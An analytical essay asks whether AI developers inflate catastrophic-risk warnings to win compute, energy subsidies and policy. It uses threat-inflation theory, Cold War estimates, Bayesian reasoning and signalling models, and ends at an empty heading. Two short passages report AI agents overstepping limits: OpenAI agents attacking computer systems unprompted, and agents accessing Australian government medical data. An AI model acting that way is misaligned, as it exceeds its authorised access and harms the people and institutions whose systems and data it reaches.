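# Could AI safety claims be inflated to justify more compute and surveillance?

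## What does it mean to inflate a threat?

Threat inflation means raising concern about a danger beyond what a disinterested analysis of the evidence would support. The term comes from political science, where scholars apply it mostly to governments that exaggerate an enemy's strength or hostility to win support for a war, a weapons programme or new powers at home. The opposite error, threat deflation, is to present a danger as smaller or more distant than the evidence supports. Either can be deliberate or result from biased judgement.

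Politicians have sometimes spoken frankly about inflating threats. In 1947 President Truman wanted money from a war-weary country to hold off communist movements in Greece and Türkiye. According to *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025), a senior senator purportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people", and Dean Acheson, who became Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that the case sometimes required language "clearer than truth". Half a century later the defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, worried about public support for the Iraq War, told his staff to "keep elevating the threat".

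A similar suspicion now falls on AI companies. They need vast amounts of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of the people who build these models also warn that AI could be catastrophic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported that the head of alignment science at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. Axios observed that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies issue such warnings while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development.

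Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the AI industry with the tobacco companies, which responded to bad news about cigarettes in 1953 by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry does the reverse and floods the public with possible future risks. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* think talk of apocalypse distracts people from harm the companies are already doing. Tech leaders reply that they are simply warning people about what is coming.

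A warning about AI risk may help its author obtain computing power, money, surveillance powers, legal authority or market position, together called "capacity" here. The question is how outsiders, who mostly cannot see the evidence, can tell a genuine risk from one that somebody has framed to expand capacity.

### The missing yardstick

Thrall and Cramer (2009) give the usual definition of threat inflation in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*. They define it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find this definition imperfect. One weakness is that there may be no disinterested analysis to compare a warning with when it is issued, because people with nothing at stake tend not to have the evidence, and those who do have it tend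 to work for the body issuing the warning.

Realists are a school of international relations that starts from states' uncertainty about one another. In Thrall and Cramer's summary, they argue that hindsight can show that leaders overestimated a threat, but not that the estimate was insincere or unreasonable when they made it, because we usually can't know what was implausible at the time. The argument has some merit, since a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain hasn't inflated the risk just because the day stays dry.

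Rosenberg offers a narrower definition, reserving "threat inflation" for people who knowingly exaggerate and using "threat emphasis" for people who sincerely believe a danger is massive and appeal to fear to get others to act. This distinction is clearer in theory, but Rosenberg concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. The wider definition, which counts biased judgement as well as intent, doesn't require outsiders to know those intentions, but it relies more on a standard for judging the actual threat, which is missing.

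Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gets some of the way round the problem. Writing about the American case for invading Iraq, he lists four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit as plausible;
- a consistent pattern of worst-case assertions about factual questions that have little to do with each other;
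- a double standard for evidence, strict with reassuring reports and lax with alarming ones;
- circular reasoning, as when officials infer hidden weapons from hostile intentions and hostile intentions from the hidden weapons.

Judging expert plausibility again requires the disinterested panel, but the other signs are in the claims themselves, so a careful reader can look for them at the time. One sign is a pattern of worst cases. If the evidence on ten unrelated questions is evenly split between an alarming and a reassuring answer, honest guesses should fall on both sides, and the chance that all ten come out alarming is about one in a thousand. Real questions are rarely so independent, so the true chance would be higher. The same signs apply to deflation, so someone who resolves every doubt in the reassuring direction is probably deflating the threat.

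### One letter, four explanations

Suppose a construction firm maintains a dam above a small town. One winter, the firm writes to the town council, saying that the dam could fail in a spring flood and asking for $40 million to strengthen it. The council has no engineers. The letter could have at least four explanations.

The firm may have inspected the wall, found it sound and written anyway, because another big contract had just fallen through. This is deliberate exaggeration, but it need not involve a lie, since almost any dam "could" fail. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines someone on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire who hears stories of skiers buried by avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is on the beginners' slopes.

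Or perhaps the firm has only one seepage gauge, which is faulty and shows three times as much water coming through the wall as really does. The engineers believe what they wrote. If any competent outsider would have read the gauge the same way, the firm has made an honest error from poor evidence and has not inflated the threat. It starts to become inflation if there were two gauges and the engineers trusted the alarming one because it fitted what they expected or wanted. Psychologists call the error a motivated bias when it comes from what people want, and Thrall and Cramer note that such bias helps explain leaders who look self-serving from outside but sincerely believe they are serving the nation. People can also overrate threats without a financial motive. *The Damocles Delusion*, a study of threat perception among states, argues that merely feeling powerful makes people rely more on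 intuition, which overrates threats.

In another version, the engineers put the chance of failure at one in 500 a year. They recommend the work because 3,000 people live below the dam and a dam should withstand more than the average flood. This is prudent worst-case planning, and whole institutions plan this way. As US defence secretary, McNamara (1967) said in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech on nuclear strategy, that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The method is honest as long as everyone knows that the figure is a worst case. But the letter did not mention the one in 500, and a council member who reads "could fail in a spring flood" may well take it as a forecast.

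Finally, there may be a crack in the wall, found by a firm that wants the repair contract and will profit from it. The firm's warning is true, but a council that ignores every letter from a firm with something to sell will ignore this one too.

The council reads the same words in every case, but each case takes different evidence to settle. The firm's internal mail would reveal the exaggeration, a second gauge would reveal the error, and asking directly for the probability would reveal the one in 500. Somebody independent has to inspect the wall to find the crack.

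Friedman thinks that scholars too readily attribute threat inflation to honest error. That explanation makes their own expertise look like the cure, and it leads to uncontroversial fixes, such as better data, that threaten no important organisation. It also overlooks dishonesty, which is hard to study because people hide it. He thinks that national errors about threats come mainly from leaders deliberately misleading the public. This is plausible as a corrective, but the best-studied case, Iraq, does not settle the matter. Kaufmann concludes that officials picked intelligence for its political usefulness, while the political scientist Robert Jervis holds that Saddam Hussein's record made the mistaken belief natural. Sarah Kreps, who sets out this disagreement in a review of the Thrall and Cramer volume, adds that generalising from Iraq alone may lead scholars to see inflation more often than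 it occurs.

### Why nobody has to conspire

Friedman's chapter explains how a large exaggeration can last for years without a plot. Suppose a programme against some danger costs $1 billion, or $10 for each of 100 million taxpayers. If ten contractors and agencies share the money, each gets $100 million. An afternoon spent finding out whether the danger is real is worth more to a taxpayer than the $10 at stake, whereas each of the ten can afford a staff to argue that it is real. So the studies, the testimony and the worried experts come mostly from one side, though the people involved may never have met and may be competing with each other. Friedman quotes the congressman Les Aspin on the American defence establishment, where "1,001 individual and basically unrelated decisions" together have the effect of a conspiracy.

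The same reasoning also predicts that some threats will be deflated, which is a point in its favour. Friedman expects little response to a danger when responding would burden a few people heavily and help everyone else slightly. When the burdens and benefits are both concentrated, he expects a fight, and a more balanced debate as a result. So whether people have reason to inflate or deflate a threat depends a good deal on the proposed remedy. An AI company might gain by playing up a danger if the remedy is a government contract for its models, and by playing down the same danger if the remedy is a halt to training.

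Secrecy makes this worse. Few private citizens can find out where a foreign country keeps its missiles, so most of what the public knows comes from the government or from analysts close to it. Kaufmann adds that officials who control secret information can release the parts that help them, and that a president's authority gives his claims an edge over those of independent critics, regardless of the quality of the evidence. AI companies have a similar advantage. According to Axios, the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. This is a reason to listen to the companies, since they may have seen something the public hasn't, but it also makes their claims hard for outsiders to check.

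Governments have a partial answer. In the United States, the intelligence agencies publish their joint judgement on a question within government as a National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes as their highest and most formal level of strategic analysis. An NIE gives a judgement about the likely course of events and does not claim to predict them. According to a CIA document on the process, every participating agency has the right to dissent from any part of an estimate, and the text or footnotes then record the disagreement. A dissent can be mistaken, but it shows that people with access to the same secrets interpreted them differently, which the headline figure alone would not show. In the "missile gap" scare around 1960, for instance, Army and Navy intelligence estimated that the Soviets had far fewer missiles than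 the Air Force did.

People also inflate threats because they believe overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how Cold War analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case, reasoning that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

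Part of this reasoning is sound. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and full protection costs $1 billion, protection is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster exceeds one in a thousand. So it can be rational to spend heavily against something that will probably never happen. But a reason to buy protection is not a reason to report the danger as more likely than it is. Garthoff points out that it was the policymakers' job to choose between the most likely threat and the worst one, and that analysts sometimes made that choice for them by hedging. Analysts and planners can then each add a safety margin. If an analyst's best guess is 100 missiles, but the analyst reports 200 to be safe and a planner doubles that to be safe again, the country arms itself against 400.

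Garthoff's other, more basic objection is that the analysts treated Soviet forces as a fixed quantity and almost never considered that Moscow might be reacting to American programmes. If it was, an overestimate meant as insurance could lead to an American build-up that helped create the threat in the estimate.

Political incentives also mostly favor overestimating threats. Rosenberg observes that politicians usually suffer more for seeming to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it, and that officials face a similar asymmetry when they decide how much to spend. But sometimes the politician who warns of a threat suffers instead. In 2012, Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat, and the exchange hurt Romney.

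### The danger and the cure

A warning usually combines a claim that a danger exists (the risk claim) with a proposed response (the remedy). Each needs its own evidence, and either can be inflated while the other is sound.

The crack in the dam may be real and $40 million still an absurd amount to spend on it, because a $2 million repair would do. Or the wall may be in no danger this spring, and clearing its blocked drains may still be well worth the money. With AI too, whether a threat is real and whether a proposed response is justified are separate questions. If a company shows that its new model can break into hospital computer networks, it does not follow that the government should store everyone's conversations with chatbots or require a licence that only the three richest developers can afford. Someone might also think the talk of human extinction is badly overblown and still want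 companies to report serious accidents, since accidents short of extinction would be reason enough.

People can also use a threat to build a coalition for a remedy only loosely connected to it. Rosenberg gives the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The Eisenhower administration and its allies in Congress then passed a huge education bill and named it the National Defense Education Act. Sputnik was real, and the schools may well have deserved the money, but the launch was not evidence that they did.

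### What a motive proves

If someone benefits from a claim, that is a reason to give their word less weight and to look harder for evidence that does not depend on it, but it does not make the claim false. If a firm would have written the same letter whether or not the wall was cracked, the council learns very little from the letter, and the wall may still be cracked.

Developers can also have a motive to play down threats. One that wants no regulation gains if the public dismisses every warning as marketing. Some of the people giving the warnings have also left the industry. The September 2026 alarm that Axios described began when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Neither his resignation nor a company's financial interest shows whether a warning is true.

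## Which AI warnings are used to argue for more computing power?

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

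Customer demand explains much of this spending, because companies need chips to provide AI. But some executives also cite the dangers of AI as a reason for more compute. Danger alone is not an obvious reason to build more of the dangerous thing, so they argue that safety research needs the largest models, that a careful company must stay at the front of the field to influence it, that defenders need stronger models than attackers, and that a democracy has to outbuild its rival.

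### Studying large models to make them safe

The research argument goes back at least to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models. Researchers need to see how those techniques behave as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people using them will be able to produce convincing evidence of it. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic safety researcher, lists failing to find enough compute as one way a company could lose the access to frontier technology that its safety work depends on.

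The claim that some dangers appear only in capable models has held up well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. By the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

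The claim that safety researchers need even larger models is weaker than the claim that they need large ones. Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and concludes that companies should slow down and use the time to study them. If he is right, safety researchers have a year or two of work to do before anyone needs to buy more chips. They also need access to models more than ownership of them. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees.

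The argument also leaves open how much compute is enough. According to Amodei, Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number, and those efforts include informing the public and advocating regulation. If, for example, safety work used 5% of a company's chips, not counting those used to train the model, the other 95% would need a different justification.

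Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety research could make dangerous technology arrive sooner, and that its work might bias its views.

### Staying at the front

Amodei (2026) argues most fully that a company should compete, rather than do its research quietly and let others compete, in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He starts from the premise that several organisations can build powerful AI and that the danger depends heavily on how they do it. On this view, a company that builds carefully can make everyone's models safer, because rivals copy its practices.

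Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. The effect is stronger for the leading company, so the argument leads to a demand for more compute. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

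The two quantities to compare are how much safer Anthropic's example makes other companies and how much sooner dangerous models arrive because one more strong competitor is in the race. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, so the company has to estimate both, and it benefits commercially if the first comes out larger. The hiring story is some evidence about the first, though it comes from an interested party, and it is not evidence about the second. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a note on the company's 2023 statement, complained that it never discussed incentives. He thought founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that any claim they would resist it needed a long defence.

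There is also no fixed limit on how much compute this reasoning can justify. A company that must stay at the frontier needs as much compute as its largest rival, and if two careful companies both reason this way, each one's purchase raises the amount the other needs.

A company could limit its AI development by promising to stop under certain conditions. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. By September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026), it had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Amodei wrote in November that the company would still stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders have no way to check what the company believes.

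### Defending against other people's AI

Amodei also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. Computer security provides good evidence for this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the makers of the web browser Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

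The Firefox figure counts actual repairs, so it is better evidence than most forecasts. But Firefox benefited from getting the model early, and Anthropic had already used the compute to train it. Giving the same model to more software makers might do more good than giving a bigger model to a few. Using the Firefox result to justify a large new purchase of chips requires assuming that attackers will soon have models that find flaws today's defensive models miss, and that finding flaws, rather than fixing them, will be what holds defenders back. Both assumptions could be true, but one month of bug fixes doesn't establish either.

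A model that can find security flaws in your own software can also find them in other people's. A rival may therefore reasonably see a defensive lead as a threat and build more computing power itself. Garthoff long ago made a similar complaint about analysts who forgot that Moscow might be reacting to Washington.

### Outbuilding China

Most of the arguments made to governments are about China. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a US House committee that "we must take decisive action to ensure America prevails". Later that year, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

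The *2028* paper argues that needing people to carry out surveillance and arrests has always limited dictatorships' reach, and that AI could remove this limit and shift the military balance. It says China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier, and that compute is the most important thing Chinese laboratories lack. Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and more exports of American AI. It thinks these policies could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead, compared with an estimated lead of at least "several months" in May 2026.

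OpenAI has made a similar case for electricity. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, along with tax credits, grants, loans and faster permits. OpenAI made the argument publicly in *Seizing the AI opportunity*, writing that "electrons are the new oil".

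The 429 gigawatts is all the new power capacity in China, including what its factories and homes will use. OpenAI's flagship data centre programme, Stargate, was aiming for 10 gigawatts. The proposed American target would also cover ordinary demand and the replacement of old power stations. The electron gap measures how fast the two countries are building power stations, and is a much weaker guide to which will have the better AI.

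Anthropic lists abundant cheap energy among China's strengths but still concludes that Chinese laboratories can't keep up, because they are short of chips. It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic therefore finds America far ahead when it measures chips, whereas OpenAI finds it behind on electricity. Each measure suits the policy that the company was asking for. Both companies may be sincere, since a company knows its own bottleneck best, but a senator who read only one of these documents would get a skewed picture of which country was ahead.

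The claim most open to inflation is that a better model would give a country lasting power over others. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* objects that a small lead means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI.

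Anthropic replies that a government could start using some new capabilities within weeks, and that a lead in compute compounds because better models help build their successors. Each side is probably right about some capabilities. An agency that already employs hackers can start using a better hacking tool almost immediately, but a better model for steering drones is not much use until somebody has built the drones and trained people to work with them.

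### Is there an "AI gap"?

RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists an "artificial intelligence gap," a hypersonic missile gap and a cobalt gap among modern American anxieties about China. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose characters worry that the Soviets might have better mine shafts in which to survive a nuclear war. Christopher Mouton, who wrote the piece, does not dismiss the modern gaps, but he objects that people treat every shortfall as a mortal threat without asking which ones matter.

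*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explicitly makes the comparison with the missile gap. In the late 1950s, American experts feared that the Soviet Union had a lead in long-range missiles, but that lead did not exist. The article adds the case of the atomic bomb, which many scientists helped to build because they feared that Germany would get there first. Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article grants that the scientists were "surely right" to start, given how little they knew, but they kept racing without a competitor because they lacked good information about Germany.

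Sceptics often cite retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led two of the Pentagon's main AI organisations. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), he warned the Senate that exaggerated claims about AI and misunderstandings of what other countries' armed forces had achieved were feeding mutual suspicion. He firmly rejected the idea that the United States had "lost" the race, because China's military was having the same trouble as the Pentagon in using AI widely. He was still challenging the "arms race" story on a podcast in July 2025, according to *Scaling Laws* (2025), an announcement by CNAS, the American defence think tank where he is a fellow. Yet in his Senate testimony he also asked for substantially more money for military AI and declared that the United States "cannot afford to slow down".

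The missile gap is an imperfect comparison. Those who warned of it thought America was behind, whereas most AI companies think America is ahead and could lose its lead. The electron gap is closer to the old pattern. More of the evidence is also public now, since anyone can try a model once it has been released. But Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models it has not released, so the real difference could be smaller or larger than it looks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake. If so, a country could spend heavily trying to match a capability its rival never had.

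The strongest evidence that the competition is real is what people in China have done and said, much of which Anthropic has collected. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to police Xinjiang on a large scale, and the Chinese military has bought models from the company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Executives at the top Chinese laboratories complain that they lack compute and blame American export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If the charges are right, Chinese demand for those chips was very strong. A government that already does these things with weaker AI would presumably do more with better AI, and a warning about this is not inflated merely because an American company makes money from the proposed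 response.

This evidence doesn't show how much compute the United States has to build. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that it could therefore probably slow down and make up the lost time later, because more compute lets it run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The paper considers several ways this could fail: China might pool its compute when American companies can't, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Others, including Elliot Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think the risk is too great.

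Anyone who asks for more compute because of China should say how large a lead would be enough. If a nine-to-one lead is too small, it is hard to see what size would be enough.

### Does danger sell?

Some critics see companies' warnings about AI as marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026) argues that companies valued this highly must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He grants that the risks can be real, but considers the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not".

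Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has studied more than seventy AI commercials. They present AI as a help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies, and he found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment in them. This is decent evidence about how companies sell AI to households, which they seem to do by making it look harmless. If fear works as a sales pitch, it presumably works on investors, but testing that would require data on whether investment rises after the warnings, which commercials don't provide.

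Sasha Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe the alarm about AI as a reversed moral panic. Respectable people usually panic about a marginal group, but here company heads raise the alarm about their own products while asking for capital, subsidised energy and lighter environmental oversight. Luccioni and LaCroix also think critics who attack "AI" as a single unstoppable force end up repeating the companies' message, which is sometimes called "criti-hype".

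Their evidence is mainly that the same people issue the warnings and make the requests. This is about as consistent with a sincere belief in staying at the frontier as with a marketing campaign. If the warnings are marketing, they have not made data centres popular. The same paper describes opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 midterm elections, and reports temporary halts to construction in places from San Francisco to Thailand. Worries about electricity, water and land explain much of that opposition, but frightening people about AI is unlikely to make them more willing to live near a data centre.

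Heidy Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) wrote *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They argue that laboratories and AI safety groups use a "purported" arms race and speculative talk of extinction to get AI into military use under weaker safety standards. As evidence, they cite the history of those standards, including a proposal by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. He proposed capping deaths from nuclear power at about 100 per million people each year, and aimed for a thousandth of that. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers compare their technology with nuclear weapons but don't accept limits of this kind.

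This objection is stronger when put in numbers. Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. That is roughly 1% a year, or 10,000 expected deaths per million people each year, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Anyone who believes that figure and keeps building AI needs an extremely good argument that their work reduces the risk. Continuing to build doesn't show that the figure is wrong, or that anyone made it up to sell something.

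A related charge is regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Companies are accused of warning of catastrophe to bring in safety rules that small rivals can't afford. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic faces this accusation. But the rules Anthropic has proposed have revenue and spending thresholds meant to cover very large developers, so start-ups would mostly be exempt. The company's commercial interest is clearer in its China policy. The *2028* paper predicts that without tighter controls, cheap Chinese models and data centres will win customers in poorer countries who might otherwise have bought from an American company.

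Slowing everyone down could also benefit whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race, preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He also questions whether the industry should police itself.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

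The idea that AI might improve itself beyond human control is much older than the companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces it from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, through the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. So the companies did not invent the fear to sell their products, though they may still find it useful. The idea's age also doesn't make it true. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that people have repeated these warnings for years while journalists hardly asked where they came from.

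Some people have given up jobs to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

Jacob Coxon's resignation that month got far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He insisted that the fears were not a "marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*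 (2026).

The warning accused the company of recklessness shortly before a share sale and prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development, so it would be a strange advertisement. Serazio answers that it still advertises the technology's power. But if a company's warning, a resignation in protest and a call to shut the company down all count as advertising, the theory fits every possible warning and can't help anyone decide which to believe. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon, though, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two worked at the same company and had probably heard the same arguments.

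The policies people ask for are more informative than how worried they sound. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned of extinction for years, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, which would leave many chips unsold. It may benefit from alarming its donors, but it wouldn't benefit from a larger data centre. Amodei's requests are more mixed. He wants the law to limit how fast AI can build better AI, and Anthropic has delayed training its own next model, but he opposes a pause and wants to keep advanced chips from China. A legal limit that applied to every company would cost Anthropic some revenue but might leave it in the lead.

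## How much should a warning from an interested party count?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a danger is real before anyone warns of it, and the posterior odds are the odds after the warning. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the warning is if the danger is real as if it isn't.

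Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A neutral source warns 90% of the time when such a danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Its likelihood ratio is 9, so its warning raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. An interested source warns 95% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not. Its likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so its warning raises the chance from 10% to about 12%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI companies.

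If 100 out of 1,000 possible dangers are real, the interested source warns of 95 of them and about 720 of the other 900, so only 95 of its roughly 815 warnings are true. It misses fewer real dangers than the neutral source does, but it raises far more false alarms.

A warning from a company with something to sell is still evidence of the danger, though weak. It would be a mistake to become less worried because of it, unless the company warns more often when there is no danger than when there is.

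If an independent test comes out positive for 80% of real dangers and 20% of unreal ones, a positive result raises the 12% estimate to about 35%, and a negative result lowers it to about 3%. The test is less accurate than the neutral source, but either result changes the estimate far more than the interested party's warning does.

The interested source is more informative when it stays quiet. If it had not warned, the chance that the danger is real would have dropped from 10% to under 3%. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is also strong evidence. If a company that would lose sales warns about 30% of real dangers and only 2% of unreal ones, its warning raises the chance from 10% to about 63%, which is more than the neutral source's warning raises it.

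Further warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Ten interested sources who each reached their view independently would raise the chance to about 38%. If all ten have read the same papers and repeat the same argument, the chance should stay close to 12%.

Much of the disagreement over AI hype is about the 80% false-alarm rate. A reader who thinks AI companies would raise a false alarm only 30% of the time should raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 26% after the same warning. The best guide to the rate would be past warnings that have since proved true or false, but there are hardly any about catastrophic AI risk. People also start from different priors. Someone who starts at 1% would still be below 5% after both the interested party's warning and the positive test.

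### Talk that costs nothing

Speakers also adapt to their listeners. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes how much an informed but biased speaker can convey when making a claim carries no direct penalty and nobody can check it.

In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number measures how dangerous an AI model is, and the company knows it but the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses a response and wants it to match the danger. The company wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen response and the one it wants.

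If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model has a danger of 0.50 would report 0.50 + b. The regulator would learn to subtract b, the company would add more, and exact figures would become uninformative. Vague words can still be informative. Suppose the company can say only "minor" or "severe". If its model is slightly dangerous, it may prefer "minor", because "severe" would bring a much bigger response than even the company wants.

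For this to work, a company on the border between two words must be equally happy with either. That condition makes each word cover a range 4b wider than the word below it. If there are N words, the widening alone takes up 2N(N − 1)b of the scale, and the scale is only 1 long. So the greatest number of words that listeners can believe is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.01, the company can send up to seven different believable messages. The limit falls to three when b is 0.05 and to one when b is 0.25 or more. With only one message, the company says the same thing whatever it knows, so the regulator ignores it.

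At a bias of 0.05, the lowest of the three messages covers dangers from 0 to about 0.13, the middle one covers those up to about 0.47, and the highest covers everything above that. A company that leans towards alarm can therefore be fairly precise about small dangers, but its strongest word covers more than half the scale. Inventing a stronger word doesn't help, because companies facing smaller dangers would use it too.

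The model assumes the regulator knows exactly how biased the company is and isn't fooled. Real audiences often don't know this, and some will take "severe" at face value, which lets the company gain by exaggerating.

### Evidence that others can check

Things are different if the speaker can prove what they say. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it. Suppose every AI company has a safety score between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and wants to look safe. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, at 50, every company above 50 will publish its score. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst have reason to stay silent, and buyers are right to treat silence as a bad sign.

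The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to raise an alarm. If it has test results showing that a model is dangerous, and can share them safely, it should want to. If it only describes the danger in strong terms, outsiders can reasonably guess that the results are weaker than the description.

This fails when outsiders don't know whether the speaker has anything to show. If half the companies had never run the safety test, and nobody could tell which, every company scoring below about 41 could stay silent and pass for one of the untested. Being able to hide this way would also give companies a reason not to run the test. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recalls that after OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. The officials had no reason to find the silence suspicious, since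 they didn't know there was anything to report.

A company may also have a good reason for secrecy. Publishing a working cyberattack to prove that a model can write one would help attackers, so an honest company and an exaggerating one can give the same excuse. A company may also mislead readers with accurate figures, by running twenty tests and publishing only the most frightening results.

With AI, outsiders may also not know whether a company has more reason to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. It may want to look powerful to investors, safe to customers and indispensable to a defence ministry. If it withholds the result of a test of how well its model can hack, the score could have been embarrassingly high or low.

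### Did the delays cost anything?

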